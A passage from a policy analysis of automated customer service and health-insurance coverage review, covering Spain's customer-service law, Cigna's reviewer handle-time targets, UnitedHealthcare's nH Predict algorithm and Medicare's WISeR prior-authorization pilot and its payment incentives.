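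In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, although many commentators treated the change as a retreat from AI, and in November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna seems to have decided that it had made human help too scarce, while continuing to automate most of the work.

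Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to keep up. In August, the bank apologized, said it had misjudged the need for the jobs and let the staff keep them.

The two cases suggest that a company can misjudge how much human help its customers need, even when it handles millions of conversations and can study all of them. Neither case is evidence about resolution-based pricing. Klarna ran its own assistant, and saving wages gave it enough reason to automate.

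There is little public evidence on how many customers are wrongly contained. Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries is encouraging, but that measure misses people who give up. One buyer with 14 human agents complained on a Zendesk support forum that its bot showed around 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, "with a lot of them being false resolutions". The buyer faced a bill of more than $10,000 a year, so it had a reason to dispute the count, and the complaint predates the tiers Zendesk introduced in 2026.

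The retailer could phone a random 200 of the customers who stopped replying and ask whether they got what they needed. At $8 a call, this would cost $1,600, compared with the $42,060 the retailer saves each month when its AI resolves 60% of contacts. If all 200 answered and 10% said they hadn't got what they needed, that estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

### Spain's customer service law

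Spain has tried to regulate waiting times and access to a person together through Law 10/2025. The official gazette published the law on December 27, 2025 (BOE, 2025), and it took effect the next day. Companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex, and Salvador (2026) reported the same deadline in October in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*.

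The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, passenger transport and post. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if they or their corporate group have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual revenue or a balance sheet above €43 million. For banks and telecommunications companies, the rules of their own sectors take precedence. The law still applies if a company hires a vendor to run its customer service or moves its call center abroad.

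Customers can demand to be served by a person. Monlex advises companies to let callers switch from a chatbot or automated menu to a person at any point, including the start. The law also limits how long callers wait. *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, by the certification company Kiwa, describes the standard as answering at least 95% of calls "on average" in under three minutes.

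That wording mixes a percentile with an average. If half the callers waited 30 seconds and the other half waited five minutes, the company would meet a three-minute average but answer only half its calls within that time. Monlex reads the standard as a percentile, which would protect callers better.

According to Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente en la normativa de protección* (2026), a company has answered a call effectively once the caller can explain the reason for the call and ask for personal attention. On that reading, a voice bot that picks up at once and offers to transfer the caller could meet the three-minute limit before any person comes on the line.

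The two rules still support each other. A time limit alone would encourage companies to answer every call with software, and a right to speak to a person does little for callers who must wait an hour. If the three-minute limit also covered the wait for a person, a company would have to employ enough staff for everyone who asks for one.

The right would also affect resolution-based fees. If 600 of the 6,000 customers whom the retailer's AI used to handle alone now asked for a person, the vendor would lose $594 a month and the retailer would pay about $4,200 more. Both would have a reason to make the option hard to find, so the right's effect would depend heavily on enforcement. Kiwa, which sells compliance services, says companies will need yearly external audits.

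The law may do more for people who don't know they need a person. It defines a complaint as any statement by a customer about a defective product or service, whatever the company calls it. Under that definition, the customer with the broken kettle would probably have made a complaint, even if the software recorded a question about returns. The company would owe her a reference number and a written receipt. According to Kiwa, it would have 15 working days to resolve the complaint, or five days if she had complained about a wrongful charge.

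A customer who reaches a person on the phone may still not get help. The law defines an operator as a human being with training suited to the sector, but does not require the operator to have any power to change a decision. An agent who could only repeat the 30-day return policy would meet this definition but could not give the customer a meaningful review.

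## Health insurance: reviewing denials under time targets

Doctors who deny treatment for US health insurers usually have the authority to approve it, unlike a call center agent who can only repeat a refund policy. But they may not have enough time to decide whether they should.

Most of the disputes concern prior authorization, the advance approval insurers require to avoid paying for unnecessary care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

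### Who signs a denial

At Cigna and other insurers, a nurse can approve a request, but a medical denial goes to a doctor, partly because many states require it. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. All three told the subcommittee that software may only approve requests and that a doctor must issue any final denial for medical reasons. Employees without clinical training can still refuse a request on administrative grounds, for example because the plan doesn't cover the service.

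Under these rules, software can approve a request at almost no cost, but every medical denial takes a doctor's time. An insurer that wants to spend less on doctors can approve more requests automatically or get its doctors to decide faster.

### Cigna's four minutes

Cigna tracked how quickly its doctors made decisions. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, examined the "productivity dashboards" for January and February 2022, which Cigna shared with more than 70 of its medical directors. The dashboards listed a handle time of four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests. For comparison, ProPublica cites testimony from a court case about the insurer Aetna that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year.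 That is about eleven minutes per case, assuming 1,800 working hours a year.

Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, but the reporters found a formula that fitted:

score = cases decided × minutes allotted per case ÷ minutes worked

It gave the exact score for 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. A doctor who did only prior authorizations would score 100% at four minutes each, 70% at 5.7 minutes and 40% at ten minutes.

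Cigna said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but did not say how. It described the four minutes as the average time its doctors took, whereas former medical directors understood it as a maximum. Cigna said the score measured how much of a doctor's time went to medical judgment instead of meetings or training. That is compatible with the reporters' formula, because multiplying the number of cases by the average time per case gives a fair estimate of the hours the whole staff spends on cases. For an individual doctor, though, the estimate can be far off. A doctor who reviews cases all day at eight minutes each scores 50%, the same as one who takes four minutes per case and spends half the day in meetings.

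Cigna set the four-minute figure for its own staff, and Rucker and Armstrong's account doesn't link it to a speed guarantee in a customer's contract. Cigna pointed out that prior authorization requests are often time-sensitive, but six more minutes of review would hardly matter to a patient who has already waited a day. The extra time would increase Cigna's payroll, however, because at ten minutes per case instead of four, it would need two and a half times as many doctors.

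### Debby Day's reviews

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022, was one of its slower reviewers. She read medical studies and patients' records before she denied a request, and she found mistakes in the files that Cigna's nurses had prepared. One nurse had listed the mother as the patient in a request to evaluate a newborn for epilepsy. Another nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. In one appeal, Cigna had refused to pay for a test because it didn't suit a patient with a sexually transmitted disease, but the patient had toenail fungus.

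Day said some of her colleagues kept up by pasting in the denial the nurse had drafted and moving on, a habit known inside the company as "click and close". In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job. When she appealed to human resources, an employee there replied that her supervisor had metrics "he must hold everyone to". Day refused to change how she worked. She remained below most of her peers on the early 2022 dashboards and retired that spring.

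Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said the dashboard was mainly for working out how many doctors it needed, though managers might discuss the figure with a doctor whose number was unusual. Cigna also denied that doctors' pay depended on handle time, but in 2019 Day's boss had told her by email that "transaction volume" was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. These statements could both be true, but to decide more cases in a fixed working day, a doctor mostly has to spend less time on each.

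Cigna argued that pressure to hurry could not encourage denials, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims". A denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and sometimes a call to the patient's doctor. Day and another former medical director said that denying was faster. Cigna may be right if the nurse's work is counted, but these doctors mostly saw cases that a nurse had already marked for denial, with the wording drafted, so agreeing would have been the least work for them. Cigna could presumably settle the matter by publishing separate average handle times for approvals and denials.

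Day's examples show that a careful doctor can catch serious errors, but they don't show how many errors her faster colleagues missed. She asked how Cigna measured quality and how often it reversed its medical directors' decisions on appeal, and said nobody would tell her. If her managers had no measure of quality, Cigna was rewarding the part of the job it could count, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about.

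### Faster reviews at UnitedHealthcare

UnitedHealthcare tried to shorten reviews with software. In April 2021, according to minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a company committee heard about a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points a doctor or nurse to the important evidence in a patient's file. In internal tests, the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. That saving was longer than the four minutes Cigna allotted for a whole decision, although the two companies may not have been timing the same work.

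If reviewers had spent that time searching through a long file, letting software do the search need not have made their reviews worse. The meeting minutes describe the tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial", and reviewers still had to verify the evidence. But a reviewer who checks only the pages the tool selects cannot tell what it missed. UnitedHealthcare could test whether reviewers catch such omissions by giving them files in which the decisive evidence is on a page the tool did not select.

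The committee also considered an "auto authorization model" that sorted requests into those the software could approve and those that needed a person. Early tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The company said it had validated the increase, which it attributed to reviewers finding evidence against approval that the original review had missed. Clinicians still issued the denials. The committee tentatively approved the model in May, after members expressed concern about the cost of increasing manual review.

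Critics of automation would expect faster and stricter decisions, but the company's explanation is also plausible. A better search of the file should turn up reasons to deny that a tired reviewer overlooked. It should also turn up overlooked reasons to approve, so it would help to know whether the tests found any. Some of the increase could also come from the sorting. If reviewers deny 10 of 100 requests, and software then approves the 50 easiest, the reviewers' denial rate doubles to 20% with no extra denials.

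These tools are a poor explanation for the rise in denials that most concerned the subcommittee. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, while its denial rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. If the company's reviewers had become hastier in general, denials should have risen for other kinds of care too.

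### naviHealth and the pressure to agree

The increase was steepest for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. Medicare had temporarily relaxed some admission requirements during the pandemic, so stricter federal rules don't explain the increase. UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought a company called naviHealth in 2020. UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute cases to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was naviHealth's first full year in charge of them.

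naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need from the records of similar patients. For one patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, it projected a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer told the subcommittee that naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. A single match could be a coincidence, but the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth set employees performance goals that required them to keep closely to the algorithm's predictions.

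UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the nH Predict algorithm did not decide whether to admit patients, and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

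If STAT's account is right, naviHealth's reviewers were not free to disagree with the algorithm, and a contract that guaranteed them more time per case would not have fixed that.

### What a denial saves

In post-acute care, an insurer saves far more by denying a request than it spends reviewing it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used Medicare spending figures to estimate that the average stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 cost about $14,650, and 30 days of home health visits about $1,907. An insurer that refused the facility and paid for the home visits at those prices would save roughly $12,700. Cutting ten minutes from a doctor's review would save $50, even if the doctor's time cost $5 a minute.

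In a May 2019 presentation, CVS calculated that denying Medicare Advantage members' requests for inpatient facilities had saved more than $660 million the year before. It later gave a lower priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". After Humana held training sessions that stressed to reviewers how much long-term acute care hospitals cost, its denial rate for requests for these hospitals rose, and in 2022 it was 54% higher than in 2020. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used automation in its denials.

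Based on these documents, savings explain the rise in post-acute denials better than speed does. The two could still work together, because a hurried doctor is less likely to question a denial that also saves the company $12,700. Investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on each request to separate the two effects, and the Senate report doesn't include those figures.

### Denials that insurers reversed

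In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, the kind of care the stroke patient needs. The last column below is the share of denials that patients appealed multiplied by the share of appeals they won.

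| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The 95% reversal rate on appeal drew the most attention, and UnitedHealthcare's rate was higher, at 99.7%. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for skilled nursing, and that patients or their doctors appealed 2,445 of those denials and won 2,313. UnitedHealthcare received 42% of the appeals, or roughly 1,030, so it upheld only about three of the appealed denials. The other 18 insurers reversed about 91% of theirs, so UnitedHealthcare alone does not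 account for the high average.

Patients and hospitals presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 11,000 or so denials that were not appealed may have been sounder. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, 17% of all denials were wrong if the unappealed ones were all correct, and 95% were wrong if the unappealed ones were as weak as the appealed ones. An earlier study by the inspector general avoided this problem by re-examining a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019. It covered all kinds of care and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspector general now plans a similar check of case files for post-acute care.

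A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from a doctor. The reviewer may have decided correctly on an incomplete file. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also protect their plans' star ratings, Medicare's public quality scores, by reversing denials for the few patients who appeal. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's rating.

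UnitedHealthcare's 99.7% reversal rate on appeal is troubling whether nearly all of the appealed denials were mistakes, its first reviews routinely relied on inadequate files, or patients won simply by appealing. An initial denial also delayed admission by five to six days on average across the three kinds of care, according to KFF. A stroke patient who won her appeal could have spent most of a week in a hospital bed without intensive rehabilitation.

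UnitedHealthcare knew about its reversals well before these reports. In December 2022 its employees discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal, with the stated aim of "making the correct decision early". Using appeals this way is sensible if the company applies what it learns to every similar patient, but the Senate report suggests that it may instead have been trying to identify the patients likely to appeal. That would not help someone wrongly denied who was too ill or confused to object.

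naviHealth handled half of all the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. HHS OIG took this as a reason to ask whether contractors get enough training and oversight. Outsourcing alone can't explain the difference, though, because the other contractors denied fewer requests than the insurers did. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how sick the patients were.

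Insurers object that the data are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, said that insurers have since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their markets, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had at least levelled off by June 2024, when it was 12.9%, compared with 12.6% in 2022. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and its next update is due on December 7, 2026.

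Neither report states how long reviewers spent on a case or what the insurers' contracts with naviHealth required. In a July letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how many employees and contractors review post-acute requests each year, how many of them are doctors, and how many requests they receive (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). The senators did not ask directly for review times or targets, but the answers could be used to calculate the average caseload, and so the most time reviewers could have had per case on average.

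### The lawsuits

Patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth partly over the companies' own promises about clinicians. The California case against Cigna concerns PxDx, the system its doctors used to sign denials in bulk, not the dashboard. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the judge had dismissed several other claims.

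By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two remaining plaintiffs would ask the court by October 29 to let them represent other patients, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Healthcare Dive reports that Humana also faces a lawsuit over its use of algorithms to deny care to Medicare Advantage members.

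The families of two deceased members brought the UnitedHealth case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. Federal law blocked several of their claims, but they can still argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contract with members, because its plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions is still unresolved. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to name experts who would support a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over a new defense against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

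UnitedHealth said in a sworn statement to the court that naviHealth does not use the nH Predict algorithm for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. If that was also true in June 2024, the algorithm played no part when UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of inpatient rehabilitation requests that month, a far higher rate than for skilled nursing.

The plan documents promised a clinician's involvement but set no minimum time for it. UnitedHealthcare could therefore argue that it kept this promise even if a doctor approved the software's answer in four minutes. The case may still produce the best evidence yet on how naviHealth managed its reviewers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the medical directors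 and care coordinators who made post-acute recommendations. Those records should show whether naviHealth judged these employees on speed, on agreement with nH Predict, or on both.

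## Medicare's WISeR contracts: pay for denials, deadlines and required review

The US government publishes many of the terms on which it hires vendors to review coverage requests, whereas a court had to order UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it managed its reviewers. Since January 2026, six technology companies have reviewed requests for certain treatments in Original Medicare, the part of Medicare that the government runs itself, under a CMS pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS pays the vendors only for denials. They have a deadline for each decision, and a clinician must review every denial.

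Before WISeR, original Medicare seldom required approval in advance. WISeR covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites a KFF estimate that the pilot covers 207,500 people in its first year.

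### One request from start to finish

Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, describes a retired carpenter in Washington who chose Original Medicare to avoid battles over approval, only to find a private vendor screening his spine injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a request like his goes through these steps:

1. The doctor sends the request to the state's vendor, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims.
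2. The vendor checks it against Medicare's coverage rules, using software and clinicians. If the request meets the rules, the vendor approves it, and the approval lasts 120 days.
3. If the request seems to fail, a clinician reviews it before the vendor issues a denial, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation".
4. The vendor typically sends its decision within three days of receiving the request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
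5. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes. With each resubmission he can ask for a peer-to-peer discussion with a clinician who specializes in the condition.
6. To appeal, the doctor has to give the injection first and bill Medicare, which then denies the claim. He must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not cover it.

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the vendor reviews it. The doctor has 45 days to send the medical records, and the vendor has three days to decide once it has them all.

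These rules make approval the quickest decision. Software can approve a request on its own, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes "auto-approvals" as the aim wherever possible. A vendor that runs out of clinicians can therefore meet its deadline by approving more requests. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS show that Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, planned to do this. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

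Missing records can give a vendor a reason to deny a request instead. When a doctor has already treated the patient, the three days begin only after all the records arrive, but the guide doesn't describe a similar delay for requests made before treatment. If an MRI report is still missing on the third day, the vendor can miss its deadline, or it can deny the request as insufficient and let the doctor resubmit it. The denial meets the deadline and, under the guide's criteria, seems to earn the vendor a fee if the doctor never follows up.

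### What a denial pays

For each denial that qualifies, the vendor receives

regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient gets the treatment, not counting the patient's share. CMS usually calculates it from the previous 12 months of claims. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's regular contractors in that state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the vendor doesn't earn money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on the vendor's score for the quarter.

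With an invented benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, the payments are:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $900 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $855 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $810 |

The worst vendor therefore earns $90 less per denial than the best. If a careful review takes 40 minutes instead of four, the extra time costs $36 for a nurse at $1 a minute, or $180 for a doctor at $5 a minute. The $90 would more than cover the nurse's extra time but only half of the doctor's.

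When a careful reviewer finds that the software was wrong, the vendor has to approve the request and loses the entire $900 fee. The multiplier can reward a vendor for taking care over denials that turn out to be right, but it is too small to offset the fee lost on each wrong denial that a reviewer catches.

The score combines accuracy, which CMS checks by audit, with timeliness and possibly other measures. The Participant Guide doesn't show how points are divided between speed and accuracy, because CMS keeps the scoring details in a separate Data Reporting Guide. Whatever the split, the bands limit its effect. A vendor already at 85 gains nothing from improving either. If accuracy were worth 40 points out of 100, a vendor with no accuracy points could still score 60 and lose only 5% of its fees. If timeliness were worth 20 points, a perfectly accurate vendor that was always late would score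 80 and lose the same 5%.

Press reports have put the vendors' share of savings at 10% to 20% rather than 25%. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* gives EFF's figure of "as much as 20%". These reports may reflect older terms, since CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, but the guide's version history doesn't list the previous rate. The adjustments explain only part of the gap. In the example, the vendor receives between 20.25% and 22.5% of the benchmark, and a top-scoring vendor's share would fall to 10% only with a 60% discount.

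### Safeguards that need someone to object

The quality score is only one of the protections against wrongful denials. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also lists these:

- A vendor earns nothing for a denial that a resubmission or appeal overturns, and it must repay the fee if the appeal succeeds later.
- It receives one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request.
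- It bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission.
- CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the program for poor performance.

The first of these is much stronger than the multiplier, because it takes away the full $900. But it works only if the doctor or patient objects. Suppose a vendor's software drafts 40 denials, eight of them wrong, and its clinicians cost $1 a minute. One vendor reviews each draft for 40 minutes and catches all eight mistakes, while another spends four minutes on each and catches none. If nobody contests the denials, and the second vendor gets the lowest quality score, they earn:

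| | Careful vendor | Hasty vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Denials issued | 32 | 40 |
| Fee per denial | $900 | $810 |
| Total fees | $28,800 | $32,400 |
| Cost of review | $1,600 | $160 |
| Left after review | $27,200 | $32,240 |

The hasty vendor comes out $5,040 ahead. Ignoring the small cost of handling resubmissions, it falls behind only if doctors or patients get at least seven of the eight wrong denials overturned.

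Appeals alone are unlikely to do that. People appealed only 18% of skilled nursing denials in Medicare Advantage, and just 7% of denied claims in an analysis of insurers' data described by The Hertel Report, a health industry newsletter. A WISeR appeal is harder because someone has to risk paying for the treatment first. Resubmission is much easier, since it takes only the doctor's time and the patient doesn't need the injection beforehand. The protection therefore depends mostly on how persistent doctors' offices are, and a busy clinic may decide that a low-cost injection isn't worth a third attempt.

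CMS argues that a single payment and unlimited resubmissions give vendors a reason to get the first decision right. But repeated reviews cost vendors little compared with the fee. At $40 per careful review, a vendor could review the same request 22 times for less than its $900 fee. The vendor also has a financial stake in the outcome of a resubmission, because approving it cancels the fee for the first denial.

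An approval cancels the earlier fee only if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the first decision. After that, the guide treats the request as new for payment purposes. A patient who gives up in January and tries again in June could get approval, and the vendor would still keep its fee for the January denial.

CMS can audit vendors and remove them from the program even if no one objects to a denial. A removed vendor would lose all its future fees from the program, which CMS plans to run through 2031, so the threat of removal could easily outweigh the 10% quality adjustment. To act on that threat, CMS has to find the wrong denials itself by having clinicians reread enough of the files. An audit that checked only for a clinician's signature would miss them, and the Participant Guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

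### Missed deadlines

CMS was soon warning its vendors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports on letters that the agency sent to four of the six in the first three months:

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
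| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it had met deadlines since February 28 |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extension | None in the released records |

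CMS also threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for a correction plan. That is a heavier penalty than the multiplier, which can reduce payments by at most 10%.

One request in the records that EFF released went unanswered for 83 days. Washington state's university medical system used to get urgent approvals in one day and standard ones in three, according to a report by the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from the state. By April both took 15 to 20 days. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 100 of the system's patients were waiting for steroid injections.

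The letters describe broken portals and unsent decisions, so careful reading by clinicians doesn't seem to have caused most of the documented delays. Medicare also requires a tracking number for each request, and the regional contractor's system can take 24 to 36 hours to produce it, which is up to half of the three-day limit. Vendors can decide before the number arrives, but doctors need it to get paid. According to PYMNTS, doctors in Arizona had claims refused for treatment the vendor had approved because the number had not arrived. One Ohio medical provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for it.

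### How many requests the vendors denied

Two vendors alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix denied more than it approved. In Texas, by contrast, the vendor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved after review.

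The meaning of the Texas figures depends on who prompted the second look. If Cohere's own physicians reversed the software's drafts before a decision went out, the required review is catching many mistakes. If patients' doctors had to resubmit with better paperwork, the first denials may have been correct given what was submitted but still delayed care that Medicare covers. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to submit, and says most approved requests get an answer the same day.

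For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. WISeR's vendors should probably approve a smaller share, because CMS chose treatments with a history of overuse. The fee doesn't explain the difference between Texas and Washington as easily, since the formula is the same in both states. Doctors' paperwork, the mix of treatments or stricter reviewers at Virtix could account for it.

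Approval rates alone don't show how many denials were wrong. In June, Democrats in Congress pressed CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In their letter, published by the Office of Representative DelBene, they complained that the agency had released no comprehensive figures. They also overstated the evidence from Medicare Advantage, writing that insurers overturned 95% of denied post-acute requests. That figure covers only the skilled nursing denials that people appealed. A fairer test of WISeR would be to have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of its denials, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

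### The government's defense and its critics

CMS has a reasonable case for checking these treatments. An unnecessary nerve stimulator exposes a patient to surgery, and possibly to bleeding and infection. CMS points out that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, and that doctors learn in advance whether Medicare will pay. CMS also planned to introduce an exemption in July for doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved. This should free the most reliable doctors from the process, although vendors can't earn fees on an exempt doctor's requests.

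Critics object to how CMS pays for WISeR reviews. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant quoted by Think Global Health, calls the payment terms "a structurally biased compensation design". The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they have no comparable stake in whether a claim is approved. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that the program creates administrative barriers and delays critical care instead of reducing waste.

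The critics are right about the incentive, but the records don't show how often vendors acted on it. Hanson notes that CMS's letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything would have earned it no fees on those requests, so at least one vendor was willing to give up money when it wasn't ready to review. The formula makes denials more attractive than approvals whatever the deadline. Multitask theory would predict the same neglect of careful review if CMS paid for denials and set no deadline.

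### Attempts to end the program

Members of Congress have tried several times to stop WISeR. The House Appropriations Committee voted to block its funding in September 2025, but the February 2026 spending law left the ban out, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect.

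DHInsights' *WISeR under fire in Congress amid reports of delays in Washington state* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats introduced a resolution on May 20 to overturn the program. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. The House committee had approved another funding ban in June, this time covering any similar program in Original Medicare, but that bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. Hanson reports that this law expires on December 11, 2026, giving opponents another chance to attach a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

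## What review time gains and what delay costs

CMS sets no minimum time for reviewing WISeR denials. A minimum would help patients only if reviewers catch more errors when they have more time, and if catching those errors is worth the wait. Much of the evidence is about other experts who work to deadlines, such as patent examiners, drug regulators and radiologists.

### Experts with less time

The US Patent Office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application and checks every two weeks whether they are keeping up. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and communicating with the applicant's lawyer. Each promotion cuts the time allowed by 10% to 15%.

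In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to measure the effect of review time. They followed individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners didn't get easier ones. Some promotions and raises left the allotted hours unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

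When a patent examiner's review time fell by about half, her grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. She searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected applications as obvious, a kind of rejection that takes especially long to write. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, because the same inventors had less success at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application.

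This is strong evidence that the amount of time examiners have affects their decisions, but weaker evidence that the hurried decisions were wrong, because that conclusion assumes examiners with enough time usually get it right.

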